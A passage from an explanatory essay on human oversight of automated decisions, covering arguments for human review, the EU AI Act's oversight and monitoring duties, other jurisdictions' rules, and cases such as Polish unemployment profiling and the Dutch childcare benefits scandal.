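Reviewers can also discriminate, so the court wanted uniform rules for them. It also excluded machine learning systems that can change their own criteria without human intervention or review. If nobody can tell why a program matched a passenger, the reviewer has nothing to check, and the passenger may be unable to show a court that the result was discriminatory.

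Human review can miss indirect discrimination because reviewers see one passenger at a time, and this kind of discrimination usually shows only in proportions. A reviewer might find a sound reason to keep each of 20 matches and never notice that 18 of the passengers have the same background. The CJEU partly addressed this problem by requiring criteria that help reviewers check the databases and the software's own criteria. It also noted that the data protection officer and the national authority must monitor the processing for discrimination.

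### A case unlike the others

If software made as many mistakes as officials, the protective argument for a human would be much weaker, but other arguments do not depend on accuracy. One is **individual justice**, which Binns (2019), in *On the Apparent Conflict Between Individual and Group Fairness*, describes as the idea that people deserve to be treated as unique individuals and assessed case by case.

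Individual justice differs from what computer scientists call individual fairness, which means that a system gives similar people similar outcomes. Binns points out that a system can be fair in that sense and still be individually unjust, because it generalises between people who share the same recorded features. For example, two people with the same income and rent arrears apply for a flat. One fell behind when an employer went bankrupt, and starts a new job on Monday. If the software has no field for that, it gives both the same score.

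In *The Death of the Legal Subject*, Geddes (2022) similarly argues that, in courts, predictions drawn from whole populations are replacing careful evaluation of the person, which conflicts with the law's commitment to individualised justice. Corrêa and colleagues discuss a related claim about empathy, with one example of an employee who misses deadlines after a bereavement. A manager who understands this might offer more time, while software that only counts missed deadlines marks the employee as underperforming.

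Huq, a law professor at the University of Chicago, doubts that humans and machines differ in this way. Designers can supply a machine with evidence about the individual, and people generalise constantly, often with good reason. For example, governments require seat belts and school vaccinations based on population statistics. Evidence about one person is also not necessarily more accurate than evidence about many.

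*Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?* (2026) reports that simple decision trees using a few cues can accurately model judges' bail decisions. If a few facts settle most cases, defendants get less individual attention than they are supposed to. But a model's good fit across many cases reveals little about the rare ones. A judge who departed from a simple rule for good reasons in five cases out of 100 would look much like one who always followed it. The paper also accepts an argument for letting humans override an algorithm when the data contain errors or the case is unusual.

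An official can ask the applicant what happened and so learn a fact that nobody had thought to put on the form. This is a better reply to Huq than saying that officials avoid generalising. The official's advantage is shrinking, because a language model can also take account of the new job by reading the applicant's letter. With such a system, the argument depends on the factual question of whether the official or the software identifies more of what matters.

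The freedom to depart from a rule also lets officials treat people unequally. Two applicants may tell the same story to different officials, and only one official may be moved by it. In an essay for Psyche, Huq imagines an appeals process for school grades that mainly wealthy parents use. If human reviewers raise low grades that the children deserved, the process adds errors and favours people who were already well off. Software has an advantage in consistency because it usually gives the same output for the same input.

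The principle that like cases should be treated alike, which Binns traces to Aristotle, still allows discretion. The applicant with the new job differs from the other one in a relevant way, so approving that application treats nobody unfairly, as long as the next person in the same position gets the same answer. An override not based on such a fact is favouritism. Rules like those the CJEU wanted for passenger data can help to distinguish fair overrides from favouritism, but the more exactly they specify what reviewers should consider, the less freedom reviewers have to consider relevant facts that nobody foresaw.

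### Someone who can understand and answer

The argument from dignity is that a person should be judged by someone who can understand and answer them. Solove and Matsumi argue that decisions about people involve emotional and moral considerations that algorithms are not ready to handle, and may never be. They add that automated decisions rely too much on what can be counted, which changes the nature of the decision. When a score replaces a housing officer's judgment, for example, a decision about whether a family should have a home becomes an estimate of how likely they are to pay the rent.

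Philosophers often trace the idea to Kant's principle that nobody should treat a person merely as a means. Germany's Constitutional Court has relied on human dignity to forbid the state from treating people as objects and depriving them of their rights.

Many people feel demeaned by automated decisions. In *'It's Reducing a Human Being to a Percentage'*, Binns, Van Kleek and colleagues (2018) ran three experiments on how just such decisions seem to people, and participants' concerns included indignity, arbitrariness and generalisation. But knowing that a decision was automated could also ease their sense of injustice. A study of perceptions can establish that people feel demeaned, but not that they have been wronged.

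Having a human make a decision does not guarantee that it respects dignity. In the 2006 ruling that Huq cites, the German court struck down a law that allowed the armed forces to shoot down a hijacked plane in some circumstances, although a human would have given the order. Cigna's doctors were also human, and they can hardly have looked at the claims they refused.

Huq also questions whether people can insist on reasons from a machine when the state so often gives them none. The US Supreme Court, for example, turns away most appeals without explanation. Automated decisions do have reasons behind them, because designers chose what to predict, which data to use and which features to include. Huq thinks these reasons may be harder to rewrite afterwards than a judge's, since they are fixed in code.

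Reasons fixed in advance can explain why rent arrears count against applicants in general, but they do not address an applicant's claim that these particular arrears mean nothing because the employer who caused them no longer exists. Someone has to listen to that claim and be open to persuasion. This defence of the argument also limits it. The applicant must be able to reach a human who understands the decision and can change it, but a human need not take every decision. An employee who can only read out the score does not meet this requirement.

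### Who answers for the decision

Corrêa and colleagues base the argument from accountability on the limits of legal liability, which is supposed to repair harm and deter people from causing it. An AI system, which is not a person in law, cannot pay compensation, and the threat of punishment does not make it more careful. If a doctor must confirm an AI system's diagnosis, someone can be held responsible when the treatment harms the patient.

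But the law can already hold the organisation responsible. Levitina (2024), in *Humans in automated decision-making under the GDPR and AI Act*, stresses that the GDPR makes the organisation that controls the data accountable, not the employees who review decisions for it. In Uber's case, the Dutch authority could punish the company even though there was no reviewer. Adding a reviewer can make matters worse if that person is then blamed for an error they had no power to prevent.

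Accountability also includes a duty to justify what one has done, and a company can pay a fine even if nobody there can tell a driver why the software suspected fraud. Somebody has to know why the organisation relies on the system and why it let the output stand. That may well be the manager who chose the system, who can stop an error from recurring when a case handler usually cannot. The argument therefore supports having a human in command more strongly than having a human in the loop.

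The AI Act does not always give these duties to the people best placed to carry them out. The provider chooses the technical measures without knowing the setting, so Corrêa and colleagues want the provider and deployer to design them together before the system is first used, which the Act does not expressly require.

### The right to a well-calibrated decision

Huq's *A Right to a Human Decision* examines four possible grounds for such a right: accuracy, the person's interest in taking part and receiving reasons, the worry that machine decisions are unreasoned or not individual, and the wider effects of machine decisions on society. Huq finds that none of them supports a general right to a human decision, and instead proposes a right, enforceable in court, to a well-calibrated machine decision.

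In statistics, a system is well calibrated if its estimates match what happens. Of the borrowers to whom it assigns a 10% risk of default, about 10% should default. This is a weak test by itself. If 10% of all borrowers default, a system that assigns everyone a 10% risk is perfectly calibrated but useless to the lender. Huq uses the term more broadly, and includes due process, privacy and equality in the right to a well-calibrated decision.

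The proposal is attractive because human decisions are often worse than people assume. In 2018, community pressure led Flint, Michigan, to give up a machine learning tool that was very good at finding defective water pipes. The city went back to human judgement, which had a far lower hit rate. Levitina notes that in decisions about people, reviewers can bring their own biases to the outputs they are supposed to check.

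Humans are opaque too. A judge may sincerely give one reason for a decision when a different one led to it, and an auditor can't run 10,000 test cases through a judge as they can through a program. The Regulatory Review's *A Right to a Better Decision* supports Huq's position and suggests that the public may eventually call for decisions by AI.

The proposal would not necessarily have protected Catherine Taylor, who was refused help because of an error in a background check. A check that was right 99% of the time might still count as a good instrument. In the essay for Psyche, Huq accepts that a person's claim is to treatment by a well-calibrated instrument more than to a correct decision. Individual appeals might help someone like Taylor, but they might also add errors, so Huq wants review to concentrate on how the tool performs overall. Whether appeals correct more errors than they add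 depends on who appeals and how good the reviewers are.

Narayanan (2025) makes a broader objection in *What if algorithmic fairness is a category error?*, arguing that an algorithm's statistical properties are at best loosely connected to what happens to people, and that its harms can be judged only in the organisation that uses it. A well-calibrated fraud score does little harm if staff use it to decide whom to telephone, but a great deal if they stop payments before calling. This is a problem for Huq, but it does not support simply requiring human review, because a reviewer's effect also depends on the organisation.

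Huq's article deals only with decisions by the state, mainly those it makes in large numbers and has plenty of past data on. Huq excludes machines from decisions that call for moral judgement, and from those where nothing measurable reflects what matters, for example where no good measure of job performance exists.

### More accurate, for an unacceptable reason

Tasioulas (2024), in *The Rule of Algorithm and the Rule of Law*, examines AI that would replace appeal judges rather than assist them, because the values at stake are clearer in that case. An extreme case can also clarify the arguments for expecting a human to protect rights.

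A hypothetical city lends money to tenants who face eviction. Its officials wrongly refuse 60 of every 1,000 applicants, and its new software wrongly refuses 30. The software refuses one woman because several of her former neighbours failed to repay their loans. People with such neighbours do repay less often, but no official would accept that as a reason to turn her away.

A correct prediction can still violate a right. Suppose a woman is refused credit because of her neighbours' debts. If those debts largely reflect the ethnic make-up of the district, the refusal may be indirect discrimination even if she would have defaulted. Her file won't show whether it is, but a supervisor can see that the reason looks suspicious and ask for the figures. If an error meant only a wrong prediction, the protective argument would give a supervisor little reason to intervene, because someone who overrides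 a more accurate system on instinct will usually make the results worse.

She may also object that her neighbours' debts are not evidence about her. Huq sees no obvious problem with statistical evidence when the decision is a prediction, as it is here. The case would be different if the city used the same debts to accuse her of having lied about her income.

Huq explains the difference with an example adapted from the philosopher Martin Smith. A laptop's screensaver is blue 90% of the time. The owner, who is out of the room, can reasonably guess that the screen is blue, while a friend walking past can see that it is. Only the friend would have believed something else if the screen had been another colour.

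Like the owner's guess, the neighbours' debts would count against the woman whether or not she had lied. Such evidence cannot deter lying, since honesty would not have protected her. Huq doubts that this argument justifies a general right to a human decision, partly because a machine could use individual evidence too. But it does justify asking for evidence about the person before anyone accuses them of fraud. If the software has none, a human will have to look for it.

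Dignity requires that someone explain the refusal to her and listen when she says that she never met these neighbours. If that person then lends only to her, everyone else with similar neighbours remains refused unless they complain too. Removing the factor for all applicants would be fairer. Suppose this raises wrongful refusals from 30 to 35 per 1,000. The city would still do much better than its officials did, and could defend each reason it used. But five more people per 1,000 would be wrongly refused, and whoever runs the scheme should answer for that choice, because it is too large for a case handler to make.

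Huq could reach the same result, since the right to a well-calibrated decision includes equality and privacy. But an accuracy test would not have exposed the problem, because the factor made the software more accurate. Somebody had to see the reason and recognise that it was unacceptable, which would have been impossible if the software's reasons had been hidden.

Removing the factor might not be enough if the city were a criminal court, because a sentence, unlike a refused loan, condemns a person. *Justice by Algorithm* argues that sentencing algorithms need strict limits even if they become as capable as human judges, because condemnation is a valuable part of a sentence and software threatens it even in an advisory role. The paper calls for "meaningful public control" over such tools. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court set a narrower limit, holding that a risk score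 may not be the determinative factor in deciding whether an offender can be supervised safely in the community.

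## Appointing supervisors and giving them power to intervene

The AI Act divides the task of giving a human the power to correct wrong outputs between two organisations. Article 14 requires the provider to design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. Article 26(2) requires the deployer to assign this oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority" and to give them the support they need. The provider therefore largely determines what supervisors see on screen, while the deployer decides who the supervisors are, how many cases they handle and what happens to them if they disagree with the software.

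### What the provider builds and what the deployer arranges

Suppose a benefits office buys software that flags claims for possible fraud, and appoints supervisors to review each flag before the office suspends a payment. Article 14(3), in the consolidated text published by the European Commission, allows two types of oversight measure. The provider can build a measure into the system, such as a button that removes a flag, or specify one for the office to carry out, such as telephoning the claimant before confirming a flag. Either type may be enough alone if the measures are proportionate to the system's risks, autonomy and context of use.

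Oversight must also address misuse that the provider can reasonably foresee. An office with a backlog might suspend payments as soon as the software flags them and leave the reviews for later. A provider that expects this could design the software so that no suspension goes through until a supervisor has approved it.

The provider identifies the measures in both cases, and the deployer must follow the provider's instructions. But deployers may organise their own resources when they carry out those measures, according to the European Commission's *Article 26* page. If the provider instructs the office only that a qualified person should check the results, the office has no guidance on how many people to appoint or how long a check should take.

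Sometimes the provider does not know enough about its own product to write better instructions. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues, 2026) draws on work with staff of the Italian bank Intesa Sanpaolo to examine a recruitment system that uses another company's language model. The system extracts information from CVs, compares it with the job description, and scores and ranks the applicants, while recruiters make the final decision. The provider is responsible for the system's compliance but may be unable to get the technical information it needs from the model's developer. Punzi and colleagues warn that the deployer may then struggle to oversee the system. If the model overlooks foreign qualifications, for example, a recruiter sees only a low ranking, and the provider may not know how often this happens.

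### The five abilities in Article 14(4)

Article 14(4) requires the provider to supply the system so that supervisors can do five things, as far as is appropriate and proportionate. The table applies them to the benefits office. The Act does not prescribe the details in the table, but several follow the EDPS's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)*, published in May 2026 as a self-assessment tool for EU institutions.

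| The supervisor must be able to | On the screen | In the job description |
|---|---|---|
| **(a)** understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor its operation | Known weak points, such as claimants with irregular incomes, and an alert if the number of flags jumps | Training before starting and after each major update |
| **(b)** remain aware of automation bias | The claimant's file first and the flag afterwards | Practice on cases that the software got wrong |
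| **(c)** interpret the output correctly | The reasons for the flag, and how confident the system is | Knowledge of benefits law and of what the score measures |
| **(d)** decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output | A button for removing a flag that is as easy to reach as the one for confirming it | Express permission to override |
| **(e)** intervene in the system's operation or stop it | A control that halts all flagging | Who may stop the system, on what grounds, and who takes over the work |

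Stopping the system affects every claimant, whereas an override affects only one, so the office has to work out the consequences in advance. The Act calls for a halt "in a safe state". A factory robot is usually safe when it stands still, but a stopped benefits system may not be. Payments can continue if the office stops software that flags fraud, but if it stops software that calculates payments, claimants may get no money until staff take over the calculations.

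The requirement on automation bias is the weakest of the five in Article 14(4), because a supervisor can know about the bias and still give in to it. A provider might try to meet the requirement with a warning on the login page. Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) argue in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* that the requirement is out of place in the list, since automation bias is only one of many psychological influences on a supervisor. Exhaustion and lack of motivation also matter, but Article 14(4) doesn't mention them.

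They also point out that the list covers the system's output but not its input. If the software has read a yearly income as a monthly one, its explanation for flagging possible fraud will look convincing. The supervisor can discover the mistake only by seeing the input figure.

### Four conditions for effective oversight

Article 14(1) requires that people can oversee a system "effectively", but the Act does not define the word. Technical standards should eventually make the requirement more concrete. But following a standard only creates a presumption of compliance, so the courts may still have to decide what effective oversight is. Sterz and colleagues, whose fields include law, psychology, philosophy and computer science, propose a definition. They take the main purpose of oversight to be reducing risk, and argue that a supervisor is effective if and only if they meet four conditions:

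- **Causal power:** The supervisor can make a real difference to the system or its effects. A button that removes a flag does not give them this power if the office suspends the payment anyway.
- **Epistemic access:** The supervisor knows enough about the situation, including what the risk is and which action would reduce it. They do not need to know everything.
- **Self-control:** The supervisor can decide on any of the available courses of action and follow through with it. Someone who has hardly slept may lack self-control, as may someone whose work is so dull that their mind inevitably wanders.
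- **Fitting intentions:** The supervisor wants to reduce the risks, while taking suitable account of other interests. The paper gives the example of a racist who overrides a university admissions system when it ranks people of colour highly. This person may have power, knowledge and self-control, but uses them to do harm.

Competence matters only because it makes the other conditions more likely to be met, so it is not a separate condition. Each condition can be met to a greater or lesser degree, and how much is enough depends on the context. A court can therefore use the definition to identify the right questions to ask about a benefits office, but not the point at which oversight there becomes inadequate.

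The EDPS's *TechDispatch #2/2025* (2025), its paper on human oversight, adopts the four conditions but replaces self-control with "agency", which it explains as the ability to override the system when appropriate. Agency in this sense is close to causal power and leaves out the supervisor's state of mind. For example, a supervisor at the end of a ten-hour shift may be free to remove a flag but too tired to notice that it is wrong.

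The two papers also treat fear differently. For the EDPS, a supervisor who is too afraid to override the system lacks agency. Sterz and colleagues count an unattractive option as a real one, so a frightened supervisor could still have causal power. In their account, fear is more likely to affect intentions. Supervisors who must report every override may leave an output alone because they doubt they could explain the change well enough. Improving the override button will not help a supervisor who is afraid to use it, so the remedy depends on which problem an office has.

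Articles 14(4) and 26(2) deal with power and knowledge, and to some extent with self-control, but hardly at all with intentions. The law regulates what people do more easily than what they want, but employers shape what their staff want through the tasks and targets they set. Sterz and colleagues describe an HR manager who has to prevent unfairness in a hiring system and also invite only the best candidates to interview. If the only way to correct the unfairness is to invite people who look less suitable on paper, the manager cannot do both properly.

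Targets weakened human oversight in Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2016 to 2019. The scheme compared the income that welfare recipients had declared with tax data, and often sent them debt notices when the two did not match. According to the EDPS, employees in theory had the power and understanding to override the results, but management prioritised the number of notices over their accuracy, and many employees processed them without proper review. Under the AI Act, an employer could train its supervisors, give them written authority and still set such targets, unless a court held that this deprives them of "the necessary support".

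### How many supervisors an office needs

Even a well-trained supervisor with the best intentions needs time to read the file. Suppose that the benefits office's software flags 400 cases a day and that the office has three supervisors, each with 6.5 hours for reviews. Together they have 19.5 hours, or 1,170 minutes, which leaves 2.9 minutes per case. If a proper review takes 12 minutes, because the supervisor has to compare records and sometimes telephone the claimant, they can review 97 cases. To review all 400, the office would need:

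(400 cases × 12 minutes) ÷ 390 minutes per supervisor = 12.3 supervisors

In practice that means 13, assuming nobody is ill or on holiday. If one of the current three is away, the other two can review only 65 cases.

With all three at work, 303 cases a day remain unreviewed. If the office waits for a review before it suspends a payment, the backlog grows by more than 1,500 cases in a working week, and any real fraud continues for longer. If it suspends payments at once and lets supervisors lift the suspensions later, 303 people a day go without money although nobody has reviewed their cases. The office could also tell its supervisors to spend only 2.9 minutes on each case. This may be the most tempting choice, because the office could then record that a human had reviewed every case.

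Instead of hiring ten more people, the office could set the software to flag only the 97 most suspicious cases. This would miss some fraud but allow a proper review of each flag. The office could also use a tool that selects which outputs a supervisor should see. Sterz and colleagues suggest this for hiring, where the tool could set aside applicants whom the AI system had obviously assessed fairly. But then a second piece of software determines which cases a human reviews, and its mistakes are hard to notice because nobody looks at the cases it sets aside.

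The EDPS holds that an organisation should not deploy a system that needs frequent human intervention to work correctly or avoid harm. This is a sensible rule for a benefits office, where wrongly flagging someone can leave them unable to pay rent. It would be hard to apply everywhere, since the passenger screening that the CJEU upheld relies on staff to reject most of its matches.

Article 26(2) does not mention time or staff numbers, although "the necessary support" could include both. EU law on platform work is more explicit and requires companies to provide enough people for effective oversight.

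### Protection from pressure and reprisals

That requirement comes from the European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2024/2831* (2024), known as the Platform Work Directive. It applies to companies that use automated systems to organise people's work through an app or website, such as ride-hailing and food delivery platforms. Under Article 10(2), the people who oversee these systems must have the competence, training and authority to do so, including authority to override automated decisions. The directive also protects them from dismissal or its equivalent, disciplinary measures and other adverse treatment for doing this work. The AI Act uses similar words to give supervisors authority, but it does not give them this protection.

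The rest of Article 10 gives their findings some effect. At least every two years, the platform must evaluate how individual decisions taken or supported by its systems affect workers, and must involve the workers' representatives. If it finds a high risk of discrimination, or that decisions have infringed someone's rights, it must act to prevent such decisions in future, if necessary by changing the system or ceasing to use it. A human must also take any decision to restrict, suspend or terminate a worker's account. Article 10 makes no exception for contracts or consent, so a platform could not use either to justify automatic deactivations, although Article 22 of the GDPR sometimes allows this.

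Member states had until 2 December 2026 to turn the directive into national law. A supervisor at a bank or benefits office is outside its scope and must rely on general employment law. The AI Act extends the EU's whistleblower protection to people who report breaches of the Act. But overriding a system is not reporting a breach, so this protection may not help a supervisor whose manager thinks they remove too many flags.

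The EDPS checklist proposes measures that an employer could adopt without waiting for legislation, including a maximum workload for each shift, no other tasks during oversight work, and breaks for people who make high-stakes or distressing decisions. The daily quotas that the Dutch authority treats as a warning sign instead set a minimum workload. A supervisor with a limit of 32 files a day has about 12 minutes for each, compared with three minutes for a supervisor who must finish at least 130.

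The checklist also recommends "stop-the-line" authority, a phrase from car manufacturing, where a worker who notices a defect can halt the assembly line. A supervisor who suspects a problem with the whole system should be able to pause it without risking reprisals. At the benefits office, a supervisor might find six wrong flags in one morning, all on claimants who had recently changed their surname. The supervisor could remove those flags to help the six claimants, and pause the system so that it doesn't flag more people for the same reason.

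The EDPS proposes a formal procedure for cases where a supervisor disagrees with a system that is highly confident in its output, with escalation to senior management if necessary. This could protect supervisors from having to defend difficult decisions alone. It could also discourage them from disagreeing if they would have to meet with a manager instead of accepting the output with one click. The checklist is voluntary, and the EDPS states that it is not a formal test of compliance.

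### The rules in South Korea and Canada

South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since 22 January 2026, requires human management and supervision of "high-impact" AI, which includes systems for hiring and loan decisions. Article 34 lists this duty alongside risk management and the explanation of results. The duty falls on businesses that develop AI or offer products and services that use it. The Act itself does not specify what the human must be able to do, and it has no equivalent of Article 26(2) of the EU AI Act on the choice of supervisors. A business that ignores an order to correct a breach faces a fine of up to 30 million won (less than €20,000), but the government announced that it would not impose fines for at least the first year.

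Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making requires federal departments to match human involvement to the possible harm. A department answers a questionnaire that places its system on one of four levels, from minor and brief effects at level I to very serious and irreversible ones at level IV. The system may decide without direct human involvement at levels I and II, but a human must make the final decision at levels III and IV.

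In Baum and Laux's terms, Canada requires a gate for the most serious decisions. Under the AI Act, a switch is usually enough, so a high-risk system may act first as long as a supervisor can monitor it and intervene. The Canadian rule makes it more certain that a human will be involved, but the AI Act describes in more detail what that human should be able to see and do. Neither these rules nor the Korean Act limits how many cases one person may handle.

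### Poland's profiling of the unemployed

Polish job centres used profiling software from 2014 to 2019, and their staff rarely corrected its profiles. A counsellor interviewed each unemployed person and chose the closest answers from a fixed list. The software then calculated a score that placed the person in one of three profiles, which determined what help they could apply for. About a third of people were in the third profile, for which most job centres had almost nothing to offer. Nobody had a right to appeal against their profile, so the counsellor's power to change it was an important safeguard.

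Counsellors changed only 0.58% of profiles, according to labour ministry data reported in *Changing social citizenship through information technology* (Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska). *Czy algorytmy wprowadzają w błąd?* (Sztandar-Sztanderska, Kotnarowski and Zieleńska, 2021) makes clear that this rate covers the first half-year, not the whole five years. During those months, about half of the counsellors changed no profiles, and nearly a third of job centres recorded no changes.

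Changes probably became more common later. In a 2019 survey of staff at 190 job centres, 58% said they always or mostly corrected a result that seemed wrong to them, while a third said they mostly or always left it unchanged. Respondents may have exaggerated how conscientious they were, so the share who left apparent errors alone could be higher.

Overrides were rare, but judging by the job centres' own opinions, this was probably not because the software was usually right. In a 2016 ministry survey of 327 centres, described in Flaszyńska's *Profilowanie pomocy dla osoby bezrobotnej* (2020), 44.6% said that profiling did not help them direct support better, and 80.1% wanted the rules changed. Sztandar-Sztanderska and colleagues examined the scoring method after a campaign group won access to it in court, and concluded that it did not meet basic methodological standards.

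Lack of time is a better explanation. In 2014 there were 234 unemployed people for every counsellor, and by December the average interview lasted 5.2 minutes, or about 20 seconds per question. Counsellors had to type a justification only if they changed a profile. AlgorithmWatch's *Poland* reports that staff also feared repercussions from their supervisors if someone later questioned the change. The EDPS adds that some local managers discouraged or prohibited overrides.

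In its training materials, the ministry told counsellors that they could override a profile if they sensed a discrepancy between a person's attitude and their answers, and it presented the unemployed as people who might lie to get help. A counsellor who followed this advice would have used the power more to catch cheats than to correct the software's mistakes. In Sterz and colleagues' terms, the ministry was encouraging intentions that did not fit the role of protecting the people the software assessed.

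Counsellors had more influence than the override rate suggests, because they chose which answers to enter. The list had no matching answer when a person gave homelessness as an obstacle to finding work, so some counsellors entered "too much competition" or a lack of job-seeking skills. One approach was to make sure the person ended up in the third profile whatever the score. *When a Human Says "No" to a Computer* (Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska, 2022) also reports that staff worked around the algorithm without openly correcting it.

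This kind of influence can help people, for example if a counsellor enters an answer that opens up a training course. But the unemployed person could not see which answers the counsellor had selected, and nobody had to justify them. An open override would at least have left a reason on file, but the ministry made overrides burdensome. This gave counsellors an incentive to use their judgement when selecting answers instead, where it was hardest to check.

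Profiling ended in June 2019, a year after Poland's Constitutional Tribunal ruled against parts of it. The main objection was that parliament, not the government, should have decided which data the tool could use, and the rarity of overrides was not the reason for the ruling.

### Blame without control

The Polish counsellors had reason to fear blame for disagreeing with the software, but a supervisor who agrees with it may also be blamed. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish compared this problem to the crumple zone of a car, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In a moral crumple zone, the nearest human takes the blame when a system fails, despite having had little control over it, and this protects the technology and the organisation behind it.

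In March 2018, a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. The safety driver, whose job was to take over in an emergency, was reportedly watching a television show on a phone. According to the EDPS, US investigators found that this distraction prevented the driver from reacting in time, and that Uber's design did too little to keep safety drivers attentive. Prosecutors decided in 2019 not to charge Uber. The driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation.

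The driver was partly to blame, so this is not a pure case of a moral crumple zone. But Uber had asked the driver to watch a car that usually needed no help and to react within seconds when it did. Elish observes, in a passage the EDPS quotes, that people are bad at jumping into an emergency at the last minute.

Sterz and colleagues argue that a person is morally responsible for reducing a risk only if they have causal power, epistemic access and self-control. These conditions can help to judge whether blame is fair. Blaming a supervisor is unfair if they could not have changed the result, could not have known that it was wrong or could not have stayed alert. Several people can be responsible at once, so a manager who sets an impossible caseload is still to blame even if a supervisor was also careless. Sterz and colleagues warn against treating these conditions as a legal definition of responsibility,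 because legal definitions vary by field and country.

Under EU law, responsibility falls mostly on the organisation. Article 26 of the AI Act binds the deployer, not the individual supervisor, and a deployer that breaches it risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover. Member states may decide how far such fines apply to public authorities, so a benefits office might not face one. The GDPR also lets people claim compensation from the organisation that misused their data.

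Product liability offers less help to someone who has wrongly lost a benefit. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive covers software, including AI, that reaches the market after 9 December 2026, and injured people do not have to prove that the manufacturer was at fault. But it compensates them for death, injury and damage to property or data, not for a benefit that an office should have paid. The European Commission also proposed a directive to make it easier to sue over harm caused by AI, but withdrew it in 2025.

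None of these rules prevents an employer from disciplining a supervisor who missed an error, except perhaps the Platform Work Directive, whose wording fits a supervisor who overrides a decision better than one who carelessly lets it stand. The EDPS recommends that organisations respond to failures by looking for the underlying cause instead of someone to blame. To find that cause, they need records of the supervisor's working conditions as well as of the decision. If a supervisor at the benefits office confirms a wrong flag after 2.9 minutes, the log will contain their name and the time, but not the name of the manager who gave three people 400 cases, unless the office records that too.

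## Monitoring a system across many decisions

Monitoring means using logs, samples and statistics to follow a system's behaviour over many decisions. Some violations of rights are not visible in any single file. An organisation also needs many reviews to tell whether its supervisors correct more errors than they introduce.

### What one file cannot show

In an imaginary country, 11,000 parents apply for a benefit. Software flags 300 applications as possibly mistaken, and staff review every flag and make no errors of their own.

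| | Citizens | Non-citizens |
|---|---|---|
| Applications | 10,000 | 1,000 |
| Flags | 200 | 100 |
| Flags where staff find a mistake | 100 | 20 |
| Needless checks, as a share of applications | 100 (1%) | 80 (8%) |

A non-citizen is eight times as likely as a citizen to face a needless check. A reviewer who handles three flags a day sees about one non-citizen and usually clears the flag. This looks normal, because clearing wrong flags is the reviewer's job. To notice the difference, someone has to compare the flags with the 10,700 applications that the software did not flag, which the reviewer never sees.

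Even these perfect reviewers do not remove the discrimination, because parents may have to send in documents or wait for their money during the review. The EDPS makes a similar point about systems that pick out people for the police to arrest and search. The police may release someone after a human assesses the case, but that person has already been arrested.

### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

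From 2013, the Dutch tax administration used a risk classification model to select which childcare benefit applications its staff should check by hand. The model learned from examples of correct and incorrect applications. One of its indicators was whether the applicant was a Dutch citizen, although parents did not need Dutch citizenship to qualify.

Amnesty International reported in *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) that the officials who reviewed high-risk applications received no information about why the model had given an application a high score. They could still look for a missing contract or an unpaid bill, and any mistake they found would have seemed to justify the flag. Such mistakes were weak evidence that the model worked, because checks on randomly chosen parents would have turned up mistakes too. The administration often demanded a whole year's benefit back over a small error. It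 wrongly treated tens of thousands of parents as fraudsters, not all of them because of the model.

People outside the administration uncovered the pattern. The lawyer Eva González Pérez represented parents who had used the same childminding agency in Eindhoven and whose benefits had stopped in 2014. The National Ombudsman criticised the treatment of these families in 2017, and journalists at *Trouw* and RTL Nieuws and several members of parliament then pursued the matter. These parents were suspected in a separate investigation into organised fraud, so their case did not expose the model directly, but it led to questions about how the administration used nationality. The Dutch data protection authority investigated and found in July 2020 that the model's use of nationality was unlawful and discriminatory. The government resigned over the wider scandal in January 2021.

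If the screen had given "not a Dutch citizen" as a reason for the flag, an official could have discovered this problem without statistics and objected after reading one file. An explanation would help much less if the model had used something that is only correlated with nationality, such as the district where a parent lives. Each flag would then have an innocent-looking reason, and only a comparison of flag rates would reveal the effect.

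The tax administration had citizenship on file, but many organisations cannot compare ethnic groups because they hold no data on ethnic origin, whose use the GDPR restricts. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which postponed the AI Act's dates, made such comparisons easier. A new Article 4a allows deployers of high-risk systems to process this sensitive data if strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, must be insufficient for the purpose, and the deployer must delete the sensitive data once it has corrected the bias. But the article does not require deployers to look for bias, so an office that chooses not to measure its flag rates by ethnic group does not breach it.

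### The AI Act's monitoring duties

Under Article 12 of the AI Act, a high-risk system must be technically able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime. The logs must cover events that help to identify risks and substantial changes to the system, and that help the provider and deployer to monitor it. The article does not expressly mention overrides, so a provider could argue that it need only log the flags and not what supervisors did with them. In its checklist, the EDPS expressly asks organisations to record and analyse every override. A draft standard, the *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), may eventually make the logging duty more precise. CEN and CENELEC, two of the EU's official standards organisations, sent this part of the framework to their members for comment in May 2026.

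Article 26(5), which the European Commission reproduces on its website, requires the deployer to monitor the system on the basis of the provider's instructions and to pass relevant information to the provider. It adds two duties for when something goes wrong:

- If the deployer has reason to consider that the system may present a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights even when staff follow the instructions, it must suspend use of the system. It must also inform the provider or distributor and the market surveillance authority, which enforces the Act, without undue delay.
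- If the deployer identifies a serious incident, it must immediately inform the provider, and then the importer or distributor and the authority.

The threshold for suspension is fairly low, because the deployer needs only a reason to think there may be a risk. A benefits office that found that needless checks were eight times as common among non-citizens would probably meet it. But the duty depends on what the office knows. If the provider's instructions do not mention comparing groups and the office never compares them, it may never have a reason to suspend the system.

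Banks fulfil the general monitoring duty by complying with the internal governance rules in EU financial services law, so whether a bank has to compare refusals between groups of applicants may depend on those rules. Police forces do not have to pass on sensitive operational data.

Article 26(6) requires deployers to keep the automatic logs under their control for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months, unless other law provides otherwise. Six months may be enough to investigate a rejected job application, but not a pattern that takes years to emerge. The Eindhoven parents lost their benefits in 2014, and the authority reported on the model six years later. Six months of logs would not cover one full cycle of an annual benefit, so an office could hardly call that period suitable. But data protection law does not allow organisations to keep personal data longer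 than they need. An office could resolve much of this conflict by keeping monthly totals for each group after deleting the individual records.

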